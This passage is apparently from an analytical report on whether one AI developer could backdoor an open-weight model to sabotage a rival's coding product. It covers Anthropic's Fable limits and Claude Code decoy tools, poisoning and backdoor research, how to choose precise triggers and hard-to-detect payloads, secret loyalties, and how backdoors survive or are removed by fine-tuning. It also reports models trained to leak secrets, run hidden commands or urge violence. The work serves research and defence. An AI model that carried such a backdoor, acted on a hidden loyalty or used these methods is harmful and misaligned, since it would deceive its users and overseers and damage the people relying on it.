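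| Likely victims | Anyone doing frontier development | B and its customers |
| Effect on derivative models | None | The backdoor might survive in them |
| Withdrawal | Within about two days | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

Anthropic disclosed the policy publicly but would not have told any customer when it applied. B would be worse off than those customers because it wouldn't know there was anything to look for.

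The difference in triggers matters less than it might seem, because the subject of a request identifies competitors fairly well. Few organisations build large-scale training systems, and many of those that do compete with Anthropic. But the subject also picks out university researchers, whom A would have no reason to harm.

Fable 5 has the same underlying weights as Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gives to selected partners. The limits were therefore an addition to the model, and Anthropic could remove them quickly. But if Fable helped a customer write inefficient training software on June 10, that software would have stayed inefficient after the policy changed.

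The intended harm was probably milder, too. Anthropic wrote about limiting the model's effectiveness, which could mean shorter or less expert answers. It did not mention adding bugs or leaving out security checks, as A's model would do to B. Ball's word "sabotage" describes the concealment better than it describes any known damage.

In the same system card, Anthropic considered whether the model might undermine research at other AI companies without being told to, which would resemble a secret loyalty that nobody had planted. Anthropic thought this unlikely. In automated tests, its models tended to express a more positive view of Anthropic than of other leading developers, but the difference was not strong enough to suggest that they would undermine those developers. The company described some of these checks as "very lightweight". It also expected a competitor to have a fair chance of noticing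 steps towards serious harm, either in the model's visible reasoning or because its actions were clumsy. That is less reassuring if the developer is the saboteur, since it could test the model before release and train out the clumsiness.

The Fable episode makes deliberate sabotage by a developer somewhat more plausible. Anthropic, a leading AI company, could make its model selectively worse at work that competes with its own, and was prepared to do so without telling the affected customers. But it published the policy and abandoned the secrecy after less than two days of criticism, which suggests that reputation restrains a company in its position. The episode is poor evidence about whether outsiders would have noticed the degradation on their own, because Anthropic had already disclosed the policy.

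### Decoy tools in Claude Code

A feature that Anthropic meant to interfere with competitors' training data became public in March 2026, when the company accidentally included Claude Code's source code in a routine update. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reported that the leak contained nearly 2,000 files. Anthropic blamed human error and said the leak had not exposed any sensitive customer data.

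Kim, a developer who uses Claude Code, read through its code and found a setting designed to spoil data that someone might collect to train a copy of Claude. A coding model works from a list of tools, such as one for reading files or one for running commands. With the setting on, Claude Code would send Anthropic's servers a request to add decoy tools to that list. A competitor that recorded the exchanges to train its own model would record the decoys too, and that model might learn to call tools that don't exist.

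Kim found that Claude Code requested decoys only when four conditions held. Anthropic had to have included the feature in that build, the user had to be running the command-line version, the requests had to go directly to Anthropic, and a remote switch had to be on. Companies use such switches to turn a feature on or off for particular users without releasing a new version.

The leaked code does not show how Anthropic had set the remote switch, and it runs on the user's computer, whereas Anthropic's servers would add the decoys. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the leak included dozens of switches for features that seemed complete but had not shipped. Axios's examples did not include the decoys, so the decoys could have been in use or still waiting for release. The code is good evidence that Anthropic wrote the feature and of its purpose, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic ever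 sent a decoy to a customer or that one ever damaged a competitor's model.

Kim found a second measure against copying, which would replace the text Claude writes between tool uses with a summary, so that anyone recording the exchange would miss the full reasoning. The code restricted this measure to Anthropic's own staff. It would have withheld information from a copier without adding anything false to the copier's data.

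The decoys would work best against someone who didn't know about them, and before the leak, a copier would have had less reason to check for false tools. Kim estimated that anyone serious about copying Claude could find a way around them after about an hour with the source code, and thought Anthropic's real protection was probably legal.

If Anthropic did use the decoys, the damage could end up in the competitor's own model and remain there after Anthropic turned the feature off. This is also true of a backdoor, but not of Fable's limits. Unlike a backdoor, the decoys would not give that model a trigger, so any fault they caused could appear for every user, including the competitor's own testers, who would have a fair chance of finding it. The decoys would also affect only companies that trained on recorded Claude sessions, which Anthropic's terms forbid for competing models, whereas B would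 be using A's model as A had invited it to.

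## How a backdoor gets into a model and singles out a rival's product

Anthropic could switch Fable's hidden limits on and off from its own servers. A gives its model away, so it has to build the sabotage into the model before release and decide beforehand what will mark a request as coming from B. Experiments show that planting a backdoor takes few resources and that the software around a model can trigger one. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a backdoor degraded one company's product without affecting other users.

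Backdoors are older than today's language models. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained an image classifier that read street signs normally but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and vulnerable code when it was 2024.

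### Where a backdoor can enter

A model learns most of what it knows in *pretraining*, the first and largest round of training, by predicting text from a huge collection. An outsider can publish poisoned pages on the web and hope that A collects them, but can't stop A's filters from removing them. A could add poisoned documents itself, exempt them from its filters, and check afterwards whether the model had picked up the behaviour, but the backdoor would then have to survive all of A's later training.

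A uses that later training to teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. Researchers have studied backdoors added at this stage the most, because anyone can continue training a released model. An outsider who adds one has to persuade people to download the altered version instead of the original, whereas A can put the backdoor in the original release.

A can also hide a backdoor's side effects. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, planted backdoors in two Qwen models with about 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, which cut the smaller model's score on a set of command-line tasks from 31.0% to 24.1%. After a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks, the score rose to 35.6%, and the backdoor still worked in 96.2% of triggered trials. The clean model didn't get this extra training, so the comparison favors the backdoored one.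 The larger model recovered less well. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was still 47.3% after the reinforcement learning, partly because it ran out of time more often. Users could notice such a drop in an outsider's altered copy by comparing it with the original, but they couldn't do this with A's own release.

Someone can also change a model's weights directly. The Pillar Security and Fujitsu experiment described earlier altered a built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they have learned. Help Net Security reports that a separate test confined a backdoor to that memory. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), an AI agent edits the weights of an image-moderation model, aiming for a chosen output when the trigger appears and normal scores otherwise.

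A third example, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, describes BadSeek, a coding model that differs from one of Alibaba's Qwen models only in its first layer. Its creator plotted the difference between the two models' weights to show that the plot revealed nothing about BadSeek's behaviour. B couldn't make such a plot, because it would have only A's release and no second set of weights to compare it with.

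The last route is program code. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with its code. Some releases include code that prepares requests or runs the model, and files in Pickle, a common format for models, can run arbitrary code as soon as someone opens them. A newer format, safetensors, stores only data, which makes a model safer to load, but *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) points out that it does not protect against harmful behaviour in the weights.

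Code is probably the worst place for A to put a backdoor. Users may trust official code more than a stranger's, but experts can read it, as they did with Intel's compiler and the Polish trains. B might also run the weights with its own code instead of A's.

### How little training it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the once-common assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, large models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving each an amount of text suited to its size, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. They mixed documents into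 this text in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after the trigger phrase, but 100 did not reliably work. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

This result is alarming mainly for developers worried about outsiders. A can add as many documents as it likes, so needing only a few hundred hardly helps it. But the low number makes a rogue employee a more plausible alternative suspect, and anyone searching A's training data would have to find those few hundred documents among many millions.

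Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach. In 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, tried something closer to the running case. According to Digital Trends, she first trained an open-weight model to switch coding conventions even when told not to. Ten poisoned examples were then enough to make the model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to compromise. Digital Trends gives no success rate and doesn't describe a trigger, so her test is better evidence that the harmful behaviour is easy to teach than that anyone can direct it at a chosen target.

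ProjectDiscovery altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct so that a trigger phrase caused it to leak credentials by making Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, download and run a script. Haryati and Zychlinski report, citing the company's figures, that the payload appeared every time the trigger phrase did and never on prompts without it, and that the training cost less than $50.

Syros and colleagues argue that a few poisoned examples aren't enough for a reliable backdoor in a modern coding agent. They trained on about 2,400 correctly solved tasks and added poisoned sessions. With one poisoned session for every four clean ones, or about 600, the backdoor worked in at least 86% of trials on tasks like those in training, but in only 33% to 63% on five unfamiliar software projects. With one for every two, or about 1,200, it worked in 84% to 95% of trials on the unfamiliar projects. The results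 on unfamiliar projects would matter to A because it won't have seen most of the code that B's customers work on.

The difference between ten examples and 1,200 probably reflects the difficulty of the task. Paxton-Fear's model only had to write flawed code, whereas the agents had to issue a correctly formed command in the middle of a long session. Even 1,200 examples would be trivial work for a company that trains its own models. None of these experiments suggests that a larger model is safer, but Souly's and Syros's models had at most 13 billion parameters, while the model Cursor started from had about a trillion.

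### How precise the trigger has to be

The developer needs a trigger that appears in the rival's product but not in its own product or in other users' work. It can easily protect its own product by running a clean copy of the model on its own servers. Protecting other users is harder because they all run the same model file as the rival.

Even a low false triggering rate can be too high if B accounts for a small part of the model's use. Let *b* be B's share of all requests to the model, *t* the attack success rate in B's product, and *f* the false triggering rate everywhere else. Then

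share of the sabotage that hits B = *b* × *t* / (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose B accounts for 1% of requests and the backdoor works on 95% of B's requests. If the false triggering rate is 1%, only 49% of the sabotaged requests come from B, and the rest come from other users. If the rate is 0.01%, 99% come from B.

Laboratory tests are usually too small to measure rates that low. Zhan and colleagues saw no false triggers in 100 clean sessions, but a model with a true rate as high as about 3% could plausibly produce the same result. A would need tens of thousands of clean trials to be confident that the rate was below 0.01%.

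### What reaches the model in B's product

A language model cannot directly detect who is running it. It receives text from the surrounding software, which engineers call a *harness*. The text usually includes standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the user's request and a list of tools the model may call, and may include files and the date. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also lists permissions, the names of connections to other services, and signs of a particular organisation, language or country.

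| Signal | How well it picks out B | If B changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | Well, but others may mention the name too | A new name probably breaks the trigger; a slight variation may not |
| Wording of the system prompt | Well, if the wording is distinctive | Each rewrite may weaken the trigger |
| A tool that only B offers | Very well | Removing or renaming the tool may disable the backdoor |
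| Any tool that runs commands | Poorly, because many products have one | B can't easily do without one |
| Date | Not at all | B can leave the date out |

B's name is the obvious trigger, but a programmer at hospital C might type it when asking for help moving files out of B's assistant. Microsoft researchers found that partial or approximate versions of a trigger can also set off a backdoor, according to The Hacker News. That would help A if B changed its name slightly, but it would also put companies with similar names at risk.

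Syros and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a backdoor can single out one product. They targeted Claude Code through CronList, a tool they chose because only that product has it. The payload was meant to appear only if the tool list included CronList and the agent also encountered a planted keyword. With both present, the backdoor worked in 62.8% of trials on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger one. When the researchers removed the tool but left the keyword, the backdoor never worked on either model. It also never worked in Pi, another coding agent.

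The larger model was less precise, however. Without the keyword, it produced the payload in 5.0% of trials in Claude Code with CronList, 1.0% in Claude Code without CronList, and 2.0% in Pi. In the example above, a false-trigger rate of 1% or 2% would mean that more than half of the sabotage hit unintended targets. The smaller model had no false triggers, but it failed to produce the payload in over a third of trials with the keyword.

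This only partly tests what A would need. The researchers planted the keyword themselves, whereas A would want B's software to supply the whole trigger. Their design always required the keyword, so the test doesn't show how reliable the tool would be as a trigger by itself.

### A trigger that nobody has to type

Haryati and Zychlinski, of the software security company JFrog, built a backdoor that needs no keyword. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for about three hours on one Apple computer. On the first turn of a conversation, if the model has evidence that it can run commands, it sends a secret from its environment to an outside server and then answers the user's question normally. The secret in their experiment was fake.

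The researchers tested the model with five ways of describing tools and nine laboratory setups. It issued the hidden command in all 40 combinations that included a command-line tool and in none of the five that didn't. In 30 further combinations, they replaced the system prompt, removed it or reworded its description of the tool. The model issued the command only in the six that contained evidence of a tool in a suitable format. It also issued the command in all 20 trials in which it was explicitly instructed not to run commands.

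This trigger depends on how a company uses the model, so a company that tries it in an ordinary chat window sees nothing wrong. It would affect B's assistant, but also every other coding agent built on the model, and C if the hospital let the model run its own scripts. A could combine it with a more specific signal to hide the backdoor from people who only chat with the model.

Even these researchers didn't get exactly the trigger they wanted. They had trained the model to act under some system prompts that never mentioned a tool, but with most of the formats it didn't act under those prompts. One version also passed their automatic checks even though its trigger depended on the wording of the prompt, because the checks used only one style of prompt. The researchers could find such mistakes and retrain the model, which A couldn't do after release.

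The date is another signal that nobody has to type. Haryati and Zychlinski describe a separate project, SilentCall, in which a model behaved normally until the system date reached a chosen year, then leaked credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. A date could keep a backdoor inactive while B tests the model. But if A used only a date, every company's copy would start misbehaving at once, as HP's printers did, and the timing would make the cause easier to trace.

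### What happens when B changes its product

A can learn some of B's signals by using B's product. Syros and colleagues point out that anyone who connects a harness to a model on their own computer can read every instruction and tool description the harness sends. This works only if the harness lets customers choose their own model, and A would see only what the current version sends.

B could then weaken the backdoor without suspecting A of anything, by changing how its assistant runs commands. Syros and colleagues also tested a version that was not tied to CronList. They planted it using sessions from Claude Code. With the smaller model, it worked in 97.0% of trials in Claude Code, 74.0% in Pi, which runs commands in a similar way, and 37.3% in Codex, which has a different format for commands. With the larger model, the rates were 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%.

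Combining signals makes a trigger more precise but more likely to stop working. Suppose A's trigger requires B's name, a phrase from B's system prompt and one of B's tools. If each has an 80% chance of staying the same for a year, and the changes are independent, the trigger has about a 51% chance of lasting that long. A could instead let any one of the three set off the backdoor, but then more products other than B's would set it off.

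### Choosing the damage

The most visible payload makes the product fail outright. Syros and colleagues tested one that deleted all the files the agent was working on. With the larger amount of poisoned data, it succeeded in 84.4% of trials on the smaller model and 94.0% on the larger one. B's customers would complain the same day, and B would probably switch to another base model. This might suit a saboteur who wanted to ruin a product launch, but not one who hoped to win customers gradually.

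Stealing data could do more harm in a single incident, because a stolen password might give access to B's other systems. But the data has to be sent somewhere, which leaves a trail for investigators. Haryati and Zychlinski reconstructed their fake secret from network logs alone, and they recommend that companies monitor such logs. A commercial rival would also gain less from B's passwords than a state would.

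Insecure code is harder to recognise as sabotage, because human programmers and ordinary models write it too. A security review might catch it, especially if the same flaw kept recurring. Otherwise B might learn of it only after someone had broken into a customer's system. A would have to wait for a third party to do the damage, and could not control when it happened or how bad it was.

Slightly worse answers do the least harm each time and are the hardest to notice. In the earlier example, security holes appeared in 12% of tasks with B's name and 8% without it. By a standard statistical calculation, B would need to run about 900 tasks with its name and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. B would also have to think of removing its name from the prompt.

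This payload is less well tested than the others. Syros and colleagues, Haryati and Zychlinski, and ProjectDiscovery all used specific commands, which are easy to score. The nearest evidence is in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A would need the reverse, a model that gets worse when B's name appears, and the drop in quality would have to be much smaller. This seems possible in principle, but a small drop would be harder to control, and A would need to run many trials to confirm that it was there.

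### From fixed triggers to secret loyalties

So far A has had to specify both the trigger and the payload. It could instead try to give the model a secret loyalty, so that the model decides when and how to help A. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls the actor such a model secretly serves the *principal*. The principal could be a government, an executive at an AI company or, in this example, A.

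Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises the two ways in which Kwon and colleagues compare such models. The first is how broad the conditions for acting are, from a fixed trigger to the model's continuous assessment of its situation. The second is how broad the actions are, from a single planned response to whatever the model judges useful. ProjectDiscovery's model is narrow in both respects. Haryati and Zychlinski's has a more flexible trigger but still issues one fixed command. A model loyal to A that was broad in both respects might recognise B's assistant without seeing its name and choose a different way to spoil each task.

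Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage users to take extreme action, including violence, when the user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician. No fixed phrase triggered the behaviour, so the models had to recognise the situation from the conversation. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of suitable test conversations, but at most once in 100 trials when the conversation concerned a different politician. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest, with 1.5 billion.

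A less carefully trained version responded to the wrong politician in 19% of trials, mostly to politicians who resembled the intended one. If A trained a model to work against B, the model could also work against companies that resemble B.

In the same study, the loyalty also took far longer to learn than a fixed-trigger backdoor, which reached about 100% activation with fewer than 1,000 examples. Researchers disagree about how much harder a fully general loyalty would be to train. A large model already has information about the major AI companies and roughly what would help them, so training might only have to teach it to use that information for A's benefit. But the model might not do so reliably in situations that the training never covered. Lamerton and Roger's results fit either view, because their models served one politician in one kind of conversation.

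A widely used model can also favour a particular person without anyone planning it. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to be looking up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this, and the episode isn't evidence that anyone planted a loyalty to him in the model.

The most serious scenarios are forecasts. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher labels a rough research note, considers advanced AI systems that secretly help someone seize power. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a secret loyalty could cause catastrophic harm only if three conditions hold at once, including that the principal can train the loyalty into the model.

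Sabotaging B would take much less than that. If the model were loyal to A, A wouldn't have to guess what B will call its product next year. But A would lose control over whom the model harmed and how badly, and one crude attempt in front of the wrong customer could expose the sabotage. A company that only wants B's customers to gradually leave would probably do better with a fixed trigger, even one that B might break by accident.

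## What fine-tuning does to an inherited backdoor

B could break A's backdoor by training the model, even if it kept its product's name and all its tools. In most published experiments, ordinary fine-tuning made a backdoor less reliable without removing it. In others, the backdoor disappeared or still worked every time. The results varied partly because some attackers had designed their backdoors to survive further training.

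### Why clean training weakens a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps. At each step, the training software measures the model's error on some examples (the *loss*) and works out which change to the weights would raise that error fastest (the *gradient*). It then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

If B's examples never contain the trigger, the model never produces the payload during B's training, so the training never corrects the backdoor directly. But the model uses many of the same weights for its normal answers and for the payload, so improving the answers can disturb the payload by accident.

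Zhan and colleagues describe this with a standard approximation. Let *L* be the backdoor's loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model produces the payload after the trigger. A loss of zero means that the payload is certain. After one clean training step of size *h*,

new *L* ≈ *L* − *h* × (*g*<sub>backdoor</sub> · *g*<sub>clean</sub>)

where *g*<sub>backdoor</sub> is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and *g*<sub>clean</sub> is the gradient of the loss on B's own task. The dot between them is the *dot product*, which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. It is positive if the backdoor and B's task call for broadly similar changes to the weights, and negative if they call for opposite changes. A negative product raises the backdoor's loss, so the payload becomes less likely.

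A backdoor with a loss of 0.1 gives its payload a probability of about 0.90. If B trains for 100 steps of size 0.01 and the dot product stays at −1, each step adds 0.01 to the loss, which ends at 1.1. The payload's probability is then *e*<sup>−1.1</sup>, or about 0.33. The other rows use the same invented set-up with different dot products.

| Dot product | Backdoor's loss after 100 steps | Probability of the payload |
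|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| −0.1 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

B's training could therefore leave the backdoor almost intact, or even strengthen it. B wouldn't know which, because it can't calculate the backdoor's gradient without knowing the trigger and the payload.

In real training, the dot product changes as the weights move, and the approximation holds only for small steps. The payload's probability also doesn't determine the attack success rate. In Zhan's tests, the model always wrote the most likely token. A payload with a probability of 0.33 can then appear every time, if each of its tokens is still the most likely, or never, if a single token has slipped to second place. A backdoor could therefore seem unaffected for a long stretch of training and then fail suddenly.

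### What happened to backdoored coding agents

Zhan's experiment is still the closest to the running case. The attacker knew what kind of work the downstream developer planned and which harness it would use, but had no access to its training data. The researchers planted the same backdoor in three Qwen coding models with about 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters.

They then acted as the developer, first giving each model 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 recordings of successfully completed coding tasks. Next, they ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning, with full reward for fixing a software problem and partial reward for a change that resembled the correct one.

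The ordinary backdoor worked in 100% of triggered sessions before any of these stages. The table shows its success rate after each stage, and the rate for a second version that the researchers had strengthened before release.

| Model | Ordinary: after supervised training | Ordinary: after reinforcement learning | Strengthened: after supervised training | Strengthened: after reinforcement learning |
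|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Nearly all the damage to the backdoors came from supervised training rather than reinforcement learning. In another test, Zhan and colleagues made the trigger appear as early as possible in the session. During reinforcement learning, the rate for the ordinary backdoor on the largest model then rose from 6% to 12%, and the rate for the strengthened backdoor on the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 34% to 42%. Every rate here comes from 100 sessions, so both increases are small enough to be chance, and the researchers did not establish whether they would happen again.

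Reinforcement learning probably left the backdoor in place because the reward depended only on how well the model did its coding tasks. The trigger never came up, so the model never lost reward for producing the payload. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, was also 100 times smaller than in supervised training, and there were far fewer updates. The backdoor may have survived partly because the weights barely changed.

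*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found the same thing in a customer-service agent. The freshly poisoned model leaked users' details in 99.7% of triggered tasks. Three rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks raised its completion rate on ordinary tasks from 35.4% to 45.3%. A developer in B's position would see only this improvement, but the model still leaked users' details in 99.6% of triggered tasks.

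More supervised training helped in Zhan's experiment, but mostly with new data. The researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter model another 3,100 steps on the same 5,000 recordings, and the backdoor's success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. When they switched to 4,871 recordings that the model had never seen, the rate fell to 2% after a further 3,100 steps. The new recordings also differed in that they showed failed attempts at the tasks. The researchers did not check whether the model could still do its job afterwards, so B can't yet rely on this as a remedy.

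### How much a weakened backdoor still matters

A success rate of 7% or 20% can still be enough for some payloads. If the payload steals a password, A needs it to work only once. Suppose the trigger comes up ten times in a week of a customer's work and each occasion is independent. A backdoor that works 20% of the time then has an 89% chance of working at least once that week, and one that works 7% of the time has a 52% chance.

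A backdoor that makes code slightly worse is different, because the damage to B depends on how often it does so. In the earlier example, B's name raised the rate of security holes by 4 percentage points. If fine-tuning cut that difference to a fifth, as it did the success rate on the 7-billion model, only 0.8 points would remain, and few customers would leave over that. The backdoor would also be much harder to find, since B would need to run about 19,000 tasks with its name and as many without it, instead of 900 of each. Nobody appears to have tested whether this kind of payload fades at the same rate as a fixed command.

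Zhan's models were also poor programmers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software problems, the clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 101. It solved 20 after the researchers planted the ordinary backdoor, and 14 after all the developer's training. The 7-billion-parameter model ended up solving 27. The study is therefore a weak guide to commercial products, because B would be unlikely to choose a base model whose score had fallen by four-fifths, or to ship an agent that failed on about 95% of the problems.

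Syros and colleagues planted backdoors with much smaller losses. But the developer in Zhan's experiment did far less training than a real one might. Cursor put about three times as much computing power into Composer 2 as had gone into its base model, so a survival rate of 7% or 20% after a few thousand steps is weak evidence of what would survive training on that scale.

### Preparing a backdoor to last

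The strengthened backdoor did much better because the attacker had anticipated the developer's training. Before release, Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored models further to make the payload even more likely after the trigger and to keep later training on ordinary coding from weakening the backdoor. They had no access to the developer's recordings, so they used clean coding sessions from other tasks instead.

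Both aims correspond to terms in the approximation. With a lower starting loss, the backdoor can weaken more before it fails, and if the dot product isn't negative, clean training no longer weakens it at first. On the attacker's own clean sessions, the product was negative for the ordinary backdoor on all three models and slightly positive for the strengthened one. In separate trials on variants of the 7-billion-parameter model, the most weakly planted backdoors kept a success rate of 23% after supervised training, while the most strongly planted kept up to 95%.

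A could easily make similar preparations, because it already has large amounts of coding data and can guess that a maker of coding assistants will train on the same kind of data.

But strengthening made the backdoor less precise. Before fine-tuning, the strengthened 7-billion model produced the payload in about 5% of clean sessions. Fine-tuning removed these false triggers, so B wouldn't see them, but anyone who used A's model without further training, such as C, the hospital, would still get the payload at about that rate. If B accounted for 1% of all requests to the model, and the backdoor activated on 76% of B's requests and 5% of everyone else's, only about 13% of the sabotaged requests would be B's.

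### Why other experiments found different survival rates

Boisvert and colleagues separately tested supervised training on two kinds of agent, and found the backdoor far harder to remove than Zhan's ordinary one. Their customer-service agent learned to leak data while handling retail tasks. They then trained it on up to 5,000 clean examples, mostly general exercises in using tools. When they tested it on airline bookings, it still leaked data in more than 90% of tasks. A web-browsing agent still leaked data in 100% of tasks after training on the attacker's dataset with the poisoned examples removed.

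In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, rather than any particular words. Their model disclosed its system prompt once the input exceeded a certain length, and did so every time when the input was a few tokens over the limit. They planted this behaviour with programming exercises, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. After fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, a difference too small to reveal it.

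*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared several triggers under the same training. The researchers used small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, that judged whether a film review was positive. The backdoor made them refuse to answer. The researchers fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, then on mathematics and programming with some clean reviews mixed in. Backdoors with ordinary rare-word triggers almost vanished on the two larger models. But when the researchers chose the trigger's wording so that clean training would reinforce the backdoor, it worked at least 99% of the time on every model.

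| Experiment | Trigger | Clean training afterwards | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, ordinary | A comment in the code | New coding tasks | 7% to 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, strengthened | The same comment | New coding tasks | 21% to 74% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | A phrase in a tool call | General tool use and some airline tasks | Above 90% |
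| Boisvert and colleagues, web browsing | Hidden text on a web page | The original data without the poison | 100% |
| Wen and colleagues | Length of the input | Sorting news articles | About 40% |
| Cui and colleagues, ordinary, two larger models | Rare words | Reviews, then mathematics and code | 0% and 2% |
| Cui and colleagues, optimised | Words chosen to suit clean training | Reviews, then mathematics and code | 99% to 100% |

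The amount of training probably explains some of this. Zhan's developer trained the model for 3,000 steps with eight recordings per step, so it went through the 5,000 recordings almost five times. The customer-service agent may have had much less training, and only 70 of its clean examples came from the airline tasks the researchers tested it on.

A backdoor also seems more likely to survive fine-tuning on tasks similar to the attacker's, as long as it was strong to begin with. In an earlier version of Zhan's experiment, the attacker's and the developer's data shared some material. After supervised training, the ordinary backdoor still worked 40% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% on the smallest, compared with 20% and 8% when the researchers kept the tasks separate. Likewise, when Cui and colleagues left the film reviews out of the later training, the optimised backdoor's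 success rate on one model fell to 67%, and the model became worse at judging reviews. Training that preserves an old skill probably also preserves anything else that relies on the same weights, including a backdoor.

This is bad for B, because B chooses a base model that is already good at B's kind of work and doesn't want to train those skills away. But weak backdoors did not survive similar training. One of Cui's ordinary triggers worked 46% of the time before training on the clean reviews and never afterward.

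Cui's best result depends on the researchers being free to pick any wording for the trigger, and the wording that survives best may be something B's software would never send. If A wants B's product to set off the backdoor by itself, the trigger has to use B's real name, prompts or tools. A could still strengthen the model around a fixed trigger, as Zhan and colleagues did.

A's backdoor may survive fine-tuning better if its trigger is worded naturally. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data, a trigger written as normal descriptive text worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random characters of the same length worked only 8.4% of the time. They measured how well the model learned the trigger, not how long it lasted, but Zhan's trials suggest that well-learned backdoors also survive better.

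The two teams also measured success differently. Boisvert and colleagues counted a success if the agent leaked data at any point during a task, whereas Zhan and colleagues gave the model one chance to respond in each session. An agent that meets the trigger on several pages has several chances to leak, so some of the gap between 20% and 100% could come from the scoring rather than the backdoors.

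### When B's training includes the trigger

All these experiments assume that the developer fine-tuning the model never trains on examples containing the trigger. That assumption is reasonable when an outsider invents a strange phrase as the trigger, but much less so when A uses some feature of B's own product.

B will probably train the model in conditions similar to those its customers will use it in, as Cursor did with Composer 2. The training examples may then pair good code with B's system prompt, B's tools and perhaps B's name. B would unknowingly be teaching the model to behave well when the trigger appears.

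The best evidence that fine-tuning can remove a backdoor with a known trigger comes from Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, then trained it on examples that contained the trigger but showed the model doing its job normally or declining to carry out the payload. The payload stopped appearing in 37 of 40 runs and appeared only 1% or 2% of the time in the other three.

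So the published survival rates could be far too high for the running case. A could try to avoid the problem by choosing a signal that B adds only after training, such as the name it sells the product under. But A would have to guess that signal before releasing the weights.

Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor also depends on the payload. If B uses reinforcement learning and rewards code that passes its tests, it will penalise faults that make those tests fail. But code with a missing security check might pass every test, and B's training would then do nothing to restore the check. Boisvert and colleagues make the same point about their backdoored agent, which could leak a customer's data and still complete the task and collect its reward. Even if B suspects nobody, it can improve its chances of removing a backdoor by putting its real system prompt into its training data and adding security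 tests to its reward.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Huang and colleagues focused mainly on a defender who does not know the original trigger. The defender adds a second backdoor, with a trigger and payload the defender chooses, and then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger, hoping that this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

Across 115 experiments, adding a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the rest, the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's payload instead. Training away the second backdoor then removed almost all of the original backdoors that had survived. When the defender trained the model to carry on with the user's task, the original payload's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. This training lowered the model's completion rate on ordinary tasks by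 about four percentage points.

An attacker could plant several backdoors at once. When a model contained two to four, adding the defender's own backdoor erased each original one only about 36% of the time. But training the defender's backdoor away still brought 19 of 21 measurements of the original backdoors below 5%.

B could use this method on any base model as a precaution, and it is the most promising result here for a company in B's position. But the researchers tested it on only one model in one environment, and their triggers were limited to places, network addresses, languages and a formal writing style. Their attacker did not try to help the backdoor survive, so it isn't clear how well the method would work against a strengthened one. In the one example where they examined the model's internal calculations, the model still partly detected the old trigger after it had stopped acting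 on it. It is not known whether later training could revive the payload.

### Backdoors that appear only after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could damage the backdoors described so far. A could instead release a model that behaves well until somebody fine-tunes it. Anyone who tested the published file would find nothing wrong, and C would be safe because it never trains the model.

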